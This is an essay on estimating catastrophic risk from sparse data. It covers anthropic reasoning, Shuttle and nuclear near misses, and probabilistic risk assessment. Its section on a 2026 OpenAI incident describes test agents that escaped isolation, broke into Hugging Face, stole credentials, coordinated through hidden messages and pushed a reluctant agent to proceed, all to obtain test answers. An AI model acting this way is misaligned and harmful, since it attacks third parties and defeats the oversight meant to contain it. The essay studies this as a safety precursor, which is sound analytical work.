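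Thomas finds a similar omission in the other two papers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took it as given that humans had survived long enough to develop science, and asked what else the record showed. But surviving that long is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. When Thomas includes that evidence, he gets the original, uncorrected bounds, even if science always takes 200,000 years to develop. For Tegmark and Bostrom's problem, he uses the fact that no catastrophe has reached Earth's region of space in 13.7 billion years. By the same 5% standard, catastrophes are at least 4.5 billion years apart on average, compared with 2.5 billion in their calculation. If Thomas is right, both papers' estimates were more cautious than necessary.

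### What the reply assumes about observers

The step from the barking dog to the Martians is the most open to dispute. Gemma's barking doesn't affect how many people exist, but a fatal eruption does, and philosophers disagree about whether that matters. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, describe two rival principles. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person should reason as if she had been picked at random from some group of observers. Under the self-indication assumption, her existence is evidence for hypotheses that make it more likely, which tend to be those with more observers. This second principle awkwardly leads people to favour theories of a crowded universe merely because they themselves exist.

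An example shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose the chance that life on a planet ends after its first generation is either 90% or 10%, with both equally likely beforehand. Each generation consists of one person. Someone who finds herself in the second generation wants to know the probability that the risk was 90%.

| Principle | Probability that the risk was 90% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayesian updating on survival | 10% |
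| Self-indication | 10% |
| Self-sampling from everyone, one inhabited planet | 10% |
| Self-sampling from everyone, very many inhabited planets | 16% |
| Self-sampling from second generations only, very many inhabited planets | 50% |

The full anthropic shadow appears only in the last row. Everyone in that row's group has survived by definition, and there are so many planets that the group is sure to have members whatever the risk. Being one of them is therefore no evidence about the risk.

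*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier online essay by Toby Crisford, reached the same conclusion. Crisford could derive the shadow only by assuming that there are very many inhabited planets and that people should compare themselves only with observers at the same point in their planet's history. "The same point" is hard to define for aliens. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of comparison group makes no real difference as long as the group is large enough for the question. A group made up only of survivors seems too small for a question about the chance of surviving.

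The 16% in the fourth row comes from the doomsday argument, a different and equally controversial idea. More planets have a second generation under the lower risk, so 47% of all observers live in one, compared with 9% under the higher risk. These shares differ by a ratio of about five to one, while the survival rates differ by nine to one. Someone who accepts this reasoning should find survival somewhat less reassuring, though still reassuring.

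Thomas tries to avoid choosing between the principles. He holds that people in normal situations should match their expectations to the known chances. Someone who knows that a coin has a 50% chance of heads should be 50% confident of heads, however many people each result would create. He concedes that this will be controversial. Others apply the rule about chances to a person who does not yet know who she is. When she finds out, she gains evidence for worlds with fewer people, and her expectations about ordinary coins may no longer match the chances. Thomas finds that unacceptable. His argument also requires Jack to treat being Jack and being Jill as equally likely whatever P is, which some Bayesians would regard as optional.

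Crisford gives a more practical reason to count survival as evidence. A player picks one of two guns at random, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. He points it at his own head, pulls the trigger and survives, and then has to play again. A player who plans to keep the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while one who plans to switch has about one in 1,000. If his survival were no evidence about which gun he had picked, he would have no reason to keep it.

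In a reply to the essay, Jonas Moss at first defended the view that people must take their own survival as given. The gun example changed his mind. He decided it was incoherent to treat existence as certain when learning about a risk but not when choosing what to do about it, although he remained uncomfortable with "pretending we could have observed non-existence". That discomfort is understandable, but it does not improve decisions in the gun example.

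Later work has mostly moved toward Thomas's view. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that reasoning about selection applies to anything that has passed through an uncertain selection, not just observers. The barking dog example suggests the same. Eli Rose, who shared Thomas's paper, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, on a forum, reported being more than 80% confident of eventually agreeing with all of it, though this was a first impression. The disagreement about observers is older than the anthropic shadow and will probably outlast it. But defenders of the shadow need to take an unusual position in that disagreement, and Ćirković and colleagues did not argue for one.

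### How much the shadow could hide about AI

Most of what people fear from AI would leave survivors to observe it, so the anthropic shadow doesn't hide it. By the working definition, an AI catastrophe might kill 60 people and leave eight billion to investigate. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10%. If one catastrophe in a thousand would kill everyone, the formula of Ćirković and colleagues gives an overconfidence factor of 1.001. If one in ten would, the factor is still only 1.1. Even people who fully accept the anthropic shadow argument can therefore interpret the absence of catastrophes much as everyone else does.

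The shadow does not hide every outcome that writers on AI call existential, either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the chance of a catastrophe that engulfs civilisation from the chance that humanity then avoids a permanent loss of its future. The paper does not count biological survival alone as avoiding that loss, because people might live on without any meaningful control over their lives. Those people could still know that the catastrophe had happened.

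For extinction, the two sides disagree about what the past four years show, but only slightly unless the supposed risk is very high. Someone might have begun with even odds between a given yearly risk of extinction through AI and no risk at all. The table shows how probable that person should now consider the risk if survival counts as evidence. If the shadow is complete, the probability stays at 50% in every row.

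| Supposed yearly risk of extinction | Chance of surviving four years | Probability of that risk now |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 40% |
| 1% | 96% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 49.9% |

If the yearly risk is about 1%, as Evan Hubinger's forecast implies, the whole dispute is over one percentage point. The dispute matters far more for natural threats. A yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 is much smaller, but humanity's 200,000 years of survival count against it by a million to one.

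Humanity's long record of surviving natural hazards cannot substitute for its short record with AI. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that their bounds hold only for risks that have stayed the same or declined over human history, and they mention artificial general intelligence among the technologies that might bring new risks. A 1% yearly risk from AI would be about 140 times their most cautious bound for all natural causes combined. The fossil record does not rule out a risk that high, because no earlier humans lived with AI.

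The anthropic shadow would make a large difference only to someone who thinks that AI has had a high chance of killing everyone in each year since 2022 and that humanity has been lucky. They would have to explain why there have been no smaller disasters, which would have left witnesses. In Jacob Steinhardt's count of wars, famines and epidemics, events ten times as deadly were about a tenth as frequent. If AI disasters roughly followed that pattern, a world that had narrowly escaped extinction several times would probably have lost one or two cities to smaller disasters.

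AI might not cause smaller disasters before a catastrophe. A system that was hostile to people and able to plan might do nothing harmful until it was confident of defeating them all at once. But if today's systems are too weak to be confident of that, the past four years were never very dangerous, and humanity did not need luck to survive them.

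## Near misses and precursors

The Space Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew when *Challenger* broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. At the 95% confidence level, 24 successful flights are compatible with a loss rate as high as about 12% per flight. NASA's managers estimated the risk at 1 in 100,000, which implies about one loss in 300 years of daily launches. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident, found that working engineers put the risk closer to 1 in 100.

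The 24 successful flights before the loss of *Challenger* could not settle this disagreement. A run that long had a 79% chance of happening at the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 and was almost certain at the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, so it lowered the odds favouring the engineers' figure over the managers' by only about a fifth. The loss of *Challenger* then raised those odds a thousandfold. NASA lost a second Shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, and ended the programme in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. That record is about 260,000 times as probable at the engineers' figure as at the managers'.

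Better evidence was available before anyone died. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the Shuttle's two booster rockets against hot gas, and the design allowed for no erosion of these rings. Yet a list of Shuttle close calls in Johnson (2012), *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report*, records problems with the boosters' gas seals on 14 of the 24 flights before the *Challenger* disaster, including each of the last ten.

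### How erosion became a sign of safety

NASA officials knew that hot gas had eroded the shuttle's O-rings on flights before Challenger, and they took the safe return of those flights as evidence that the erosion was acceptable. On one flight, the gas had eroded a third of a ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman thought this misused the term. If a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under a load it was built to carry, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. Nobody understood why the erosion varied from flight to flight, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next one.

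Officials had a mathematical model of the erosion, which assumed that the damage grew as the 0.58 power of the heat reaching the ring. The exponent was chosen because it fitted data from a similar material, but some measurements were twice what the fitted curve predicted. The strength of the gas stream also depended on holes in the putty that nobody could predict.

The record also depended on what NASA counted as a failure. Turbine blades in the Shuttle's main engines kept cracking. The usual rule in aviation counts a cracked blade as failed, but NASA came to count only blades that had broken completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

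Feynman used the main engines' past failures to estimate their risk. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half of that period, because engineers had fixed many of the early faults. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more serious failure. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so the chance of failure is about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. NASA's management claimed 1 in 100,000, while its engineers at the Marshall centre estimated 1 in 300. It would have taken many years of Shuttle flights to show who was right, since even a risk of 1 in 500 per flight leaves a 76% chance of 135 flights without a loss.

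NASA later recalculated the danger of the early shuttle flights using what it had learned by the end of the programme. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, reproduce an estimate of 1 in 12 for the first flight. A press report quoted by Westgard (2011), in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment*, gives slightly higher figures, 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. At those rates, NASA should have expected 2.6 losses in the first 25 flights. It lost one shuttle, and the chance of losing no more than one was about one in four. The record is compatible with the later estimates but does little to confirm them. The estimates also benefit from hindsight, since the analysts already knew which failures had killed two crews.

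*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), the study behind the estimates, found that the risk barely improved over the first 25 flights because nobody addressed its main causes. Neither the safe flights nor the 14 flights with leaking seals made the Shuttle safer. The risk fell in steps after the two accidents. It rose when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the fuel tank and more debris began to hit the spacecraft. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that this raised the risk by about 80%.

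### Why people discount a near miss

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same choices in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded in one, failed in another, and escaped failure only by luck in a third. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed.

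In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive through bad weather or wait. Some learned that the rover had come through similar weather undamaged. Both groups had the same figures for the chance of damage, but the earlier escapes made the risk feel smaller to those who knew about them, and they were more likely to drive on.

If nobody knows how strong a rover is, surviving three storms is evidence that it is strong, so driving on can be reasonable. But the participants already knew the probability of damage, so surviving earlier storms should not have changed their decision.

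In later experiments on hurricanes, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that the effect depends on how people hear about the escape. People told only that a house came through undamaged became less inclined to protect themselves, but also conveying how close the damage had come removed this complacency. The choices were hypothetical and little was at stake, so the experiments cannot show how much the same tendency influenced NASA. They do suggest that organisations need a way to judge near misses other than by their outcomes.

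### From a near miss to a probability

Counting near misses is not enough. Suppose that a Shuttle can be lost through its seals only if a seal first leaks. Seals leaked on 14 of 24 flights, and none of those leaks destroyed a Shuttle. By the rule of three, the chance that a leak ends in a loss is at most about 3/14. The upper bound on the chance of a loss per flight is therefore

14/24 × 3/14 = 3/24

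This is the same bound that the 24 flights gave without any knowledge of the leaks, because the number of near misses cancels out. Near misses improve the estimate only if engineers know more about how a leak becomes a loss, for example from testing seals under worse conditions than those in past flights.

American nuclear regulators study precursors, which are near misses for which analysts have estimated the probability of a particular accident. In this case the accident is core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats. In 1978 a committee reviewing the government's first large study of reactor accidents urged the regulator to analyse potentially serious events as they occurred. The regulator set up a programme to study precursors after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description*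 (2024) describes the programme.

The process starts with reports that federal rules require the plants to file. A national laboratory checks each one against a list of warning signs, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of a safety system, and drops about 85% of them. An analyst examines the rest and uses simple calculations to reject those that clearly carried little risk.

For each event that remains, an analyst uses a computer model of that plant. The model is built from event trees and fault trees, which trace how separate failures combine into an accident. The analyst marks everything that actually failed as "failed" and leaves everything else at its usual probability of failure. The analyst then calculates the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, allowing for repairs that the operators could have made in time. A second analyst checks the work, and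 if the chance is high enough for the event to count as a precursor, the plant's owner has 30 days to comment.

The programme covers hidden weaknesses as well as dramatic events. Suppose a plant has two emergency generators, and one fails its monthly test because of a fault that had disabled it since the previous test. Nothing happened during that month, but the plant might have lost outside power. If the chance of that was 1 in 300, the other generator had a 5% chance of failing, and the operators had a 10% chance of not restoring power in time, the probability of core damage was

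1/300 × 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 1 in 60,000

With both generators working, the probability would have been about 1 in 1.2 million. These figures are invented, but the method is the programme's. The increase is well above the programme's threshold of one in a million, so this broken generator would count as a precursor. An event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 or more is a "significant" precursor, which the regulator reports to Congress.

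On 22 March 1975, an engineer at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks in a wall and set fire to the material around some cables. The fire disabled all the emergency cooling systems of one reactor and the instruments that monitored the power of its core. Operators shut the reactor down and kept it cool with pumps meant for other purposes. The programme estimates a 40% chance that the fire would have led to core damage, the highest probability in the regulator's table of significant precursors.

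Adding up such probabilities estimates how many accidents to expect. The table lists 28 significant precursors between June 1973 and January 1979, and their probabilities add up to about 0.9. If they were independent, there was only about a one in three chance that none of them would end in core damage. Until the core at Three Mile Island melted two months after the last precursor, American plants had looked safe only to people who counted accidents and ignored precursors.

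This result is striking but has weaknesses. The regulator created the programme because of Three Mile Island, so its analysts assigned these numbers knowing that an accident had happened. Two events, the Browns Ferry fire and a loss of instruments at Rancho Seco in 1978, contribute 0.7 of the 0.9. The analysis can also underrate an important precursor. The table lists a probability of only 1 in 1,000 for an event at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, when a pressure relief valve stuck open. A valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island 18 months later, and operators misread what was happening and cut back the cooling water.

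The analysts can still miss things. Plants usually do not have to report the failure of one safeguard when others of the same kind still work. Most of the computer models also leave out fires inside the plant, so analysts have to judge that danger separately.

More recent results are less alarming. The latest significant precursor in the table dates from 2002, when inspectors found damage to the lid of the Davis-Besse reactor vessel, along with other faults. The estimated probability of core damage was 0.6%. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), plants submitted 165 reports in 2024, and the programme identified ten precursors. It found 74 over the decade from 2015, the fewest in any ten-year period since it began. Two of these account for about 65% of the total risk, so the number of precursors is a poor measure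 of the danger.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious AI near miss disclosed in 2026 happened in July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The models ran as agents, meaning they could use tools and take many steps without a person directing them. OpenAI had tried to cut them off from the internet, but on 8 July some of them reached it anyway. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

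According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands in 41 of the processes that serve Hugging Face's datasets, took full control of at least one machine, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into one other outside service and later gained full control of a computer cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. By then Hugging Face had announced the break-in without knowing who was responsible.

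No person told the agents to do any of this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains they were looking for the answers to their test. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave one another messages and began dividing up the work. Many already had an answer that would have passed, but they carried on because they wrongly believed the scoring also checked how they had found it. The attack therefore did not improve their results.

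Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but went ahead. One agent stopped because it judged that running commands on Hugging Face's systems would be wrong. Another agent then posted a message telling it to proceed, with a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before. In late May one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were probing the internal network, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July agents overloaded an internal server, and investigators found that the agents had taken control of it. OpenAI closed the route they had used and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the agents reached the internet again a day later.

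Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and says that the leaders handling the July outage did not grasp the significance of the messages between agents. The case closely resembles that of the Shuttle's seals, except that NASA kept flying with a fault it had decided to tolerate, whereas OpenAI repaired the particular weakness it had found. OpenAI did not yet understand why its agents kept looking for weaknesses.

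Outsiders have examined only part of this history. The 91-page analysis that OpenAI commissioned from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, concentrates on how the agents worked together. OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public therefore depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of the warnings in May and June.

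### A real hazard, or limited harm

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". On this reading, it showed that capable agents can get past technical barriers, cooperate without permission and attack outsiders when nobody asked them to. Several safeguards failed, and the company that owned the agents took more than a week to notice that they had broken into another company. OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including some that anyone can download, to reach similar capabilities soon.

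People who find the incident less alarming can point out that nobody was hurt and that OpenAI's customers lost no data. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously. OpenAI had also switched off protections that its public products use, to measure the most the models could do. It believes those protections would have flagged the attack as unsafe. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

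Both readings can be right because they concern different parts of the risk. The chance of a catastrophe is the chance that agents escape control multiplied by the chance that an escape turns into a catastrophe. The incident is strong evidence that the chance of escape is not negligible, at least in tests without the usual protections, but it provides much less information about how likely an escape is to turn into a catastrophe.

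The limited damage is only weakly reassuring. The barriers meant to contain the agents had already failed, and the agents took little because their goal was to get the answers to a test. Agents with a different goal, one that required deleting data or shutting down a service, might have done far more harm with the same access. By Feynman's standard, the breach is a safety failure even though it did little damage. It would be more reassuring if a safeguard designed to stop such an attack had stopped it early.

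To OpenAI's credit, it afterwards locked away the prototype, delayed the training of new models and increased its monitoring of agents' reasoning. GPT-6 Astra made no unauthorised attacks in OpenAI's own later test for them, which also suggests that correction can work.

### What a precursor calculation for AI would need

A nuclear analyst assessing the break-in would want to know how likely it was to become a catastrophe. Suppose that would also have required the agents to do something destructive, to reach a system whose failure could cause a catastrophe, and to act before anyone could stop them. The table gives two invented sets of probabilities for these three steps.

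| Step | Lower guess | Higher guess |
|---|---|---|
| Agents do something destructive | 1% | 10% |
| They reach a system that could cause a catastrophe | 10% | 30% |
| Nobody stops them in time | 50% | 80% |
| All three | 0.05% | 2.4% |

The results differ by a factor of 48. The lower one would fall below the nuclear regulator's threshold for a significant precursor, and the higher one is four times the figure for Davis-Besse in 2002. The available data cannot rule out either result.

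Nuclear analysts can narrow such ranges because plants regularly test their pumps and generators and record how often the equipment fails. AI companies would need similar records for their safeguards. They could, for instance, stage escape attempts and measure how often their monitors raise an alarm, how quickly staff respond and how often an agent gets through anyway. They would have to repeat the measurements for each new model, since a safeguard that contains one model may not contain the next.

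The safeguards also fail differently from backup generators. If one generator breaks, the other is usually about as likely to start as before, unless they share a fault. An agent that gets past one barrier has shown that it can find weaknesses, and it may then look for one in the next barrier. If it does, multiplying the barriers' separate failure rates would understate the risk that they all fail. In July the agents also shared their discoveries with one another, so one success made many others easier.

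To estimate risk from these incidents, analysts would need to know about nearly all the serious ones and how much the systems were used. Ten escapes in a thousand test runs imply a much higher risk than ten in a billion. Companies mostly decide for themselves what to publish, and better monitoring can raise the number of known incidents even if the behaviour is becoming rarer. OpenAI, for example, found further cases of agents communicating in secret when it searched its old training records after the break-in. Requiring companies to report serious incidents, as nuclear plants must, would make the numbers easier to compare between companies and over time.

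The nuclear programme also has the advantage of studying one kind of accident. Core damage is a definite physical state, and engineers know many of the routes to it. AI catastrophes could include a cyberattack on a power grid, a weapon built with an AI model's help or an agent pursuing a harmful goal of its own. Analysts would need a separate account of how each one unfolds. An incident such as the July break-in could be a precursor to only some of them.

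### From small harms to large ones

Another approach ignores the steps and looks at the sizes of the harms that have already happened. If many incidents cause small losses and a few cause larger ones, the pattern might show how often to expect a catastrophe. The simplest pattern is a power law, in which the share of incidents with losses above x is

(x₀ / x)^α

where x₀ is the smallest loss counted and α determines how quickly larger losses become rare. Jacob Steinhardt's finding that disasters ten times as deadly are about a tenth as frequent corresponds to an α of 1.

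A power law is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme events are much more common than under a bell curve. With an α of 1, incidents costing $1 million to $10 million do as much total damage as the far rarer ones costing $100 million to $1 billion. A short record will probably include the small losses and miss the largest, so its average loss will be much too low.

Suppose AI incidents costing more than $1 million happen 100 times a year. The table compares the larger losses implied by a power law with an α of 1 to those implied by a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. The lognormal curve is set to match the power law up to $10 million.

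| Loss above | Incidents per year, power law | Incidents per year, lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 100 | 100 |
| $10 million | 10 | 10 |
| $100 million | 1 | 0.1 |
| $1 billion | 0.1 | 0.00008 |

The power law predicts a billion-dollar catastrophe about once in ten years, and the lognormal curve predicts one about once in 12,000 years. A year of data would hardly distinguish them. They would differ most clearly in losses above $100 million, but the power law predicts an average of only one such loss a year, and a 37% chance of a year with none.

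Even if we knew that losses follow a power law, we would still be very uncertain how often to expect a catastrophe. An estimate of α from 100 incidents has a standard error of about α/10, so if the true value were 1, the estimate could easily fall anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2. When extrapolated from $1 million to $1 billion, an α of 0.8 predicts catastrophes 16 times as often as an α of 1.2. Real data on AI are poorer than this, as Zach Freitas-Groff's failed attempts to fit curves to death tolls showed.

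Extrapolating from small harms to large ones also assumes that both have the same causes. The Shuttle programme's first deaths came in March 1981, when three workers died after entering a compartment full of nitrogen. Better precautions against suffocation would have saved them, but would not have fixed the O-rings, the booster seals whose failure destroyed *Challenger*. A count of minor injuries on the ground could not have predicted that accident, whereas a count of eroded O-rings at least measured damage to the part that failed.

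Most recorded AI harms may be like the nitrogen accident. A chatbot's bad medical advice or a faulty face recognition match can ruin a life, but more such incidents would reveal little about the chance that AI agents escape control and do enormous damage. Break-ins by agents acting without instructions are much closer to that danger. A useful record would count these break-ins separately and note how far each one got, what stopped it, and whether that safeguard was designed to do so.

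## Probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear reactors

American nuclear analysts can estimate how close an incident came to a meltdown because they have a computer model of each plant. These models come from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which calculates the probability of an accident from the probabilities of its steps, so it can estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened. Reactors are a good test of PRA because enough cores have melted to compare its estimates with the actual number of meltdowns.

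*Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* points out that scientists have plentiful data for estimating losses from fires, hurricanes and dam failures, but reactors have had few accidents. By 1975, American commercial reactors of the usual water-cooled kind had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without a core meltdown. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the meltdown rate of 3/200 per reactor-year, or about one meltdown every 67 reactor-years. The government expected to have 100 reactors by about 1980, which at that rate would average 1.5 meltdowns a year. Nobody thought the risk was that high, but there was too little operating experience to show that it was lower.

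### The search for a probability

In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated, in a report known as WASH-740, that the worst plausible reactor accident would kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and suggested that the probability of such an accident was about one in a million per reactor-year. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), the commission admitted that no one would ever know the exact figure.

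An attempt to update the report in the mid-1960s raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths, because reactors had grown. A contractor working from limited operating data concluded only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year among 1,000 reactors. Another estimate, which combined failure data with judgement, ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion. The commission's regulatory staff thought the estimates useless, and the commission did not publish the update.

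Multiplying probabilities made it easy to produce very low figures. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) describes a 1966 assessment by General Electric, which built reactors, that put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million per year. The company reasoned that a reactor had three major subsystems, each of which would fail only once in a hundred years, and multiplied the three probabilities. This calculation is correct only if nothing can disable all three subsystems together.

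General Electric later claimed that the chance of a reactor failing to shut down when needed was below 1 in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the commission, called this "nonsense". Other experts' estimates ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. A manufacturing defect had disabled the shutdown relays of a reactor in West Germany.

The commission needed a probability for a severe accident. Until 1966 its experts had relied on the containment building around a reactor to hold in the radioactivity whatever happened inside. They then realised that the molten core of a large reactor might burn through its vessel and breach the building. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that after this the experts had to argue that a severe accident was possible but very improbable.

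### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next, with a branch wherever a safeguard might work or fail. Suppose that a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. The plant has two backup cooling systems, either of which can save the core, and each fails one time in 100. The core melts only on the branch where both fail. If the failures are independent, the probability per reactor-year is

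1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million

A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. One of the cooling systems might fail because its pump does not start (0.4%), because a valve sticks (0.3%) or because a technician left it switched off after maintenance (0.3%). Any one of these is enough, so they are joined by an "or" gate, and the probability that the system fails is very nearly their sum, 1%. Causes that must occur together are joined by an "and" gate, and their probabilities multiply if they are independent.

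Probabilistic risk assessment lets analysts use data on a reactor's parts when they have none on the reactor as a whole. Pumps and valves are common and fail fairly often, in power stations and elsewhere. To estimate the total risk of a core melt, analysts draw an event tree for every initial failure they can think of and add up the results.

The greatest danger in the calculation is common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards at once. Suppose that a tenth of cooling failures come from a shared cause, such as a flood or a bad batch of valves, that disables both systems. The shared cause then strikes 1 time in 1,000, and each system fails on its own 9 times in 1,000. The chance that both fail is

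0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.00108

instead of 0.0001. The core now melts about once in 925,000 reactor-years, almost eleven times as often as before.

Adding identical equipment does little to protect against a shared cause of failure. A third identical cooling system would cut the risk a hundredfold if failures were independent, but by only about 7% with the shared cause, because the flood or the faulty valves would disable that system too.

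In March 2011 a tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at the Fukushima plant in Japan. Raju supposes that each generator had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in any year. If the failures were independent, the chance of exactly 12 generators failing in the same year would be about 1 in 85 billion.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the first full PRA of nuclear power plants. About 60 people worked on it for three years. Before they finished, Congress abolished the commission and gave its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400.

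Rasmussen's team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, which is 1/300 of the upper bound from the 200 event-free reactor-years. With 100 reactors running, the chance of a melt would be about 1 in 200 each year. The team thought that most melts would kill nobody and cause less than $1 million of damage outside the plant. It put the chance of an accident that killed at least 1,000 people at 1 in 100 million per reactor-year. With 100 reactors, such an accident would be about as likely as a meteorite killing at least 1,000 Americans. The team thought its accident probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

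The commission approved the study in 1973, after Rasmussen gave a rough estimate of one in a million for a core melt with serious effects on health. His 1974 draft put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 17,000, which surprised the people who had ordered the study. Designers had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but the team found that small leaks, human errors and common-cause failures contributed more to the risk.

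The team acknowledged that it could not prove it had considered every possible accident, but thought it unlikely to have overlooked one that would greatly change the total.

### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

Critics attacked the study as soon as it appeared, and in 1977 the regulator appointed seven outside experts to review it under Harold Lewis of the University of California. They included earlier critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged event trees and fault trees sound and recommended that the regulator use them more. They could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but were certain that it was less precise than stated in the study.

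Rasmussen's team gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as they had in the fire at Browns Ferry, and this raised its estimate of the risk. The team's weak treatment of common-cause failures probably lowered the estimate.

The reviewers' harshest criticism concerned control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they enter the core. Rasmussen's team wanted the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod fails about 1 time in 10,000. If rods fail independently, all three fail 1 time in a trillion. If 1% of single failures involve all three, they fail together 1 time in a million. The team had no good way to choose between these figures, so it multiplied them and took the square root:

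√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

This gave 1 in a billion. The ordinary average of the same two figures is 1 in 2 million, which is 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues thought the lower of the two original figures was absurd, and wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind".

They also noted that some readers had mistaken the study's medians for averages. The difference grows with the uncertainty. Suppose the core-melt rate has a median of 1 in 20,000 and follows a lognormal distribution, the kind the study used. If there is a 90% chance that the true value lies within a factor of 5 of the median, the average is 1.6 times the median. If the factor is 20, the average is more than five times the median, or about 1 in 3,800. Understating the uncertainty therefore understates the average risk, even if the median is correct.

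The study also examined only two reactors in detail and applied the results to about 100. In one of the two, an automatic pump control made a meltdown after a failed shutdown ten times less likely, but some of the other reactors lacked this control. The reviewers disagreed about whether the team had missed any important kind of accident. One of them, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that a PRA could ever justify great confidence that the risk was well below the limit set by experience.

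On 18 January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, which had compared reactors favourably with aircraft, dams and other dangers. It also said it no longer considered the study's figure for the overall risk reliable. But its staff could still use PRA to compare designs and rank possible accidents, provided they had adequate data.

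Ten weeks later, the core at Three Mile Island partly melted after a routine upset, a small leak through a stuck valve, and an operator error. The study had ranked all three kinds of event among the important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator gave them too little attention in its research and rules. The accident therefore supported the study's ranking and showed how little the regulator had used it.

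The accident gave less support to the study's probability estimates. Lewis and colleagues had counted 659 reactor-years of experience with water-cooled reactors in America and abroad. At a rate of 1 melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one melt in that time was about 3%. At 1 in 4,000, the upper end of the study's range, it was 15%. One accident could not show that the study was wrong, but it was evidence for the higher figures.

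The industry's researchers defended the original estimate. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, from the Electric Power Research Institute, concluded that the study's figures were too low by less than a factor of four, if at all, and were probably too high. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981) argued that the core-melt estimate could not be too low. Part of its evidence was the record of the US Navy's reactors, whose relevance to power plants Lewis and colleagues had questioned.

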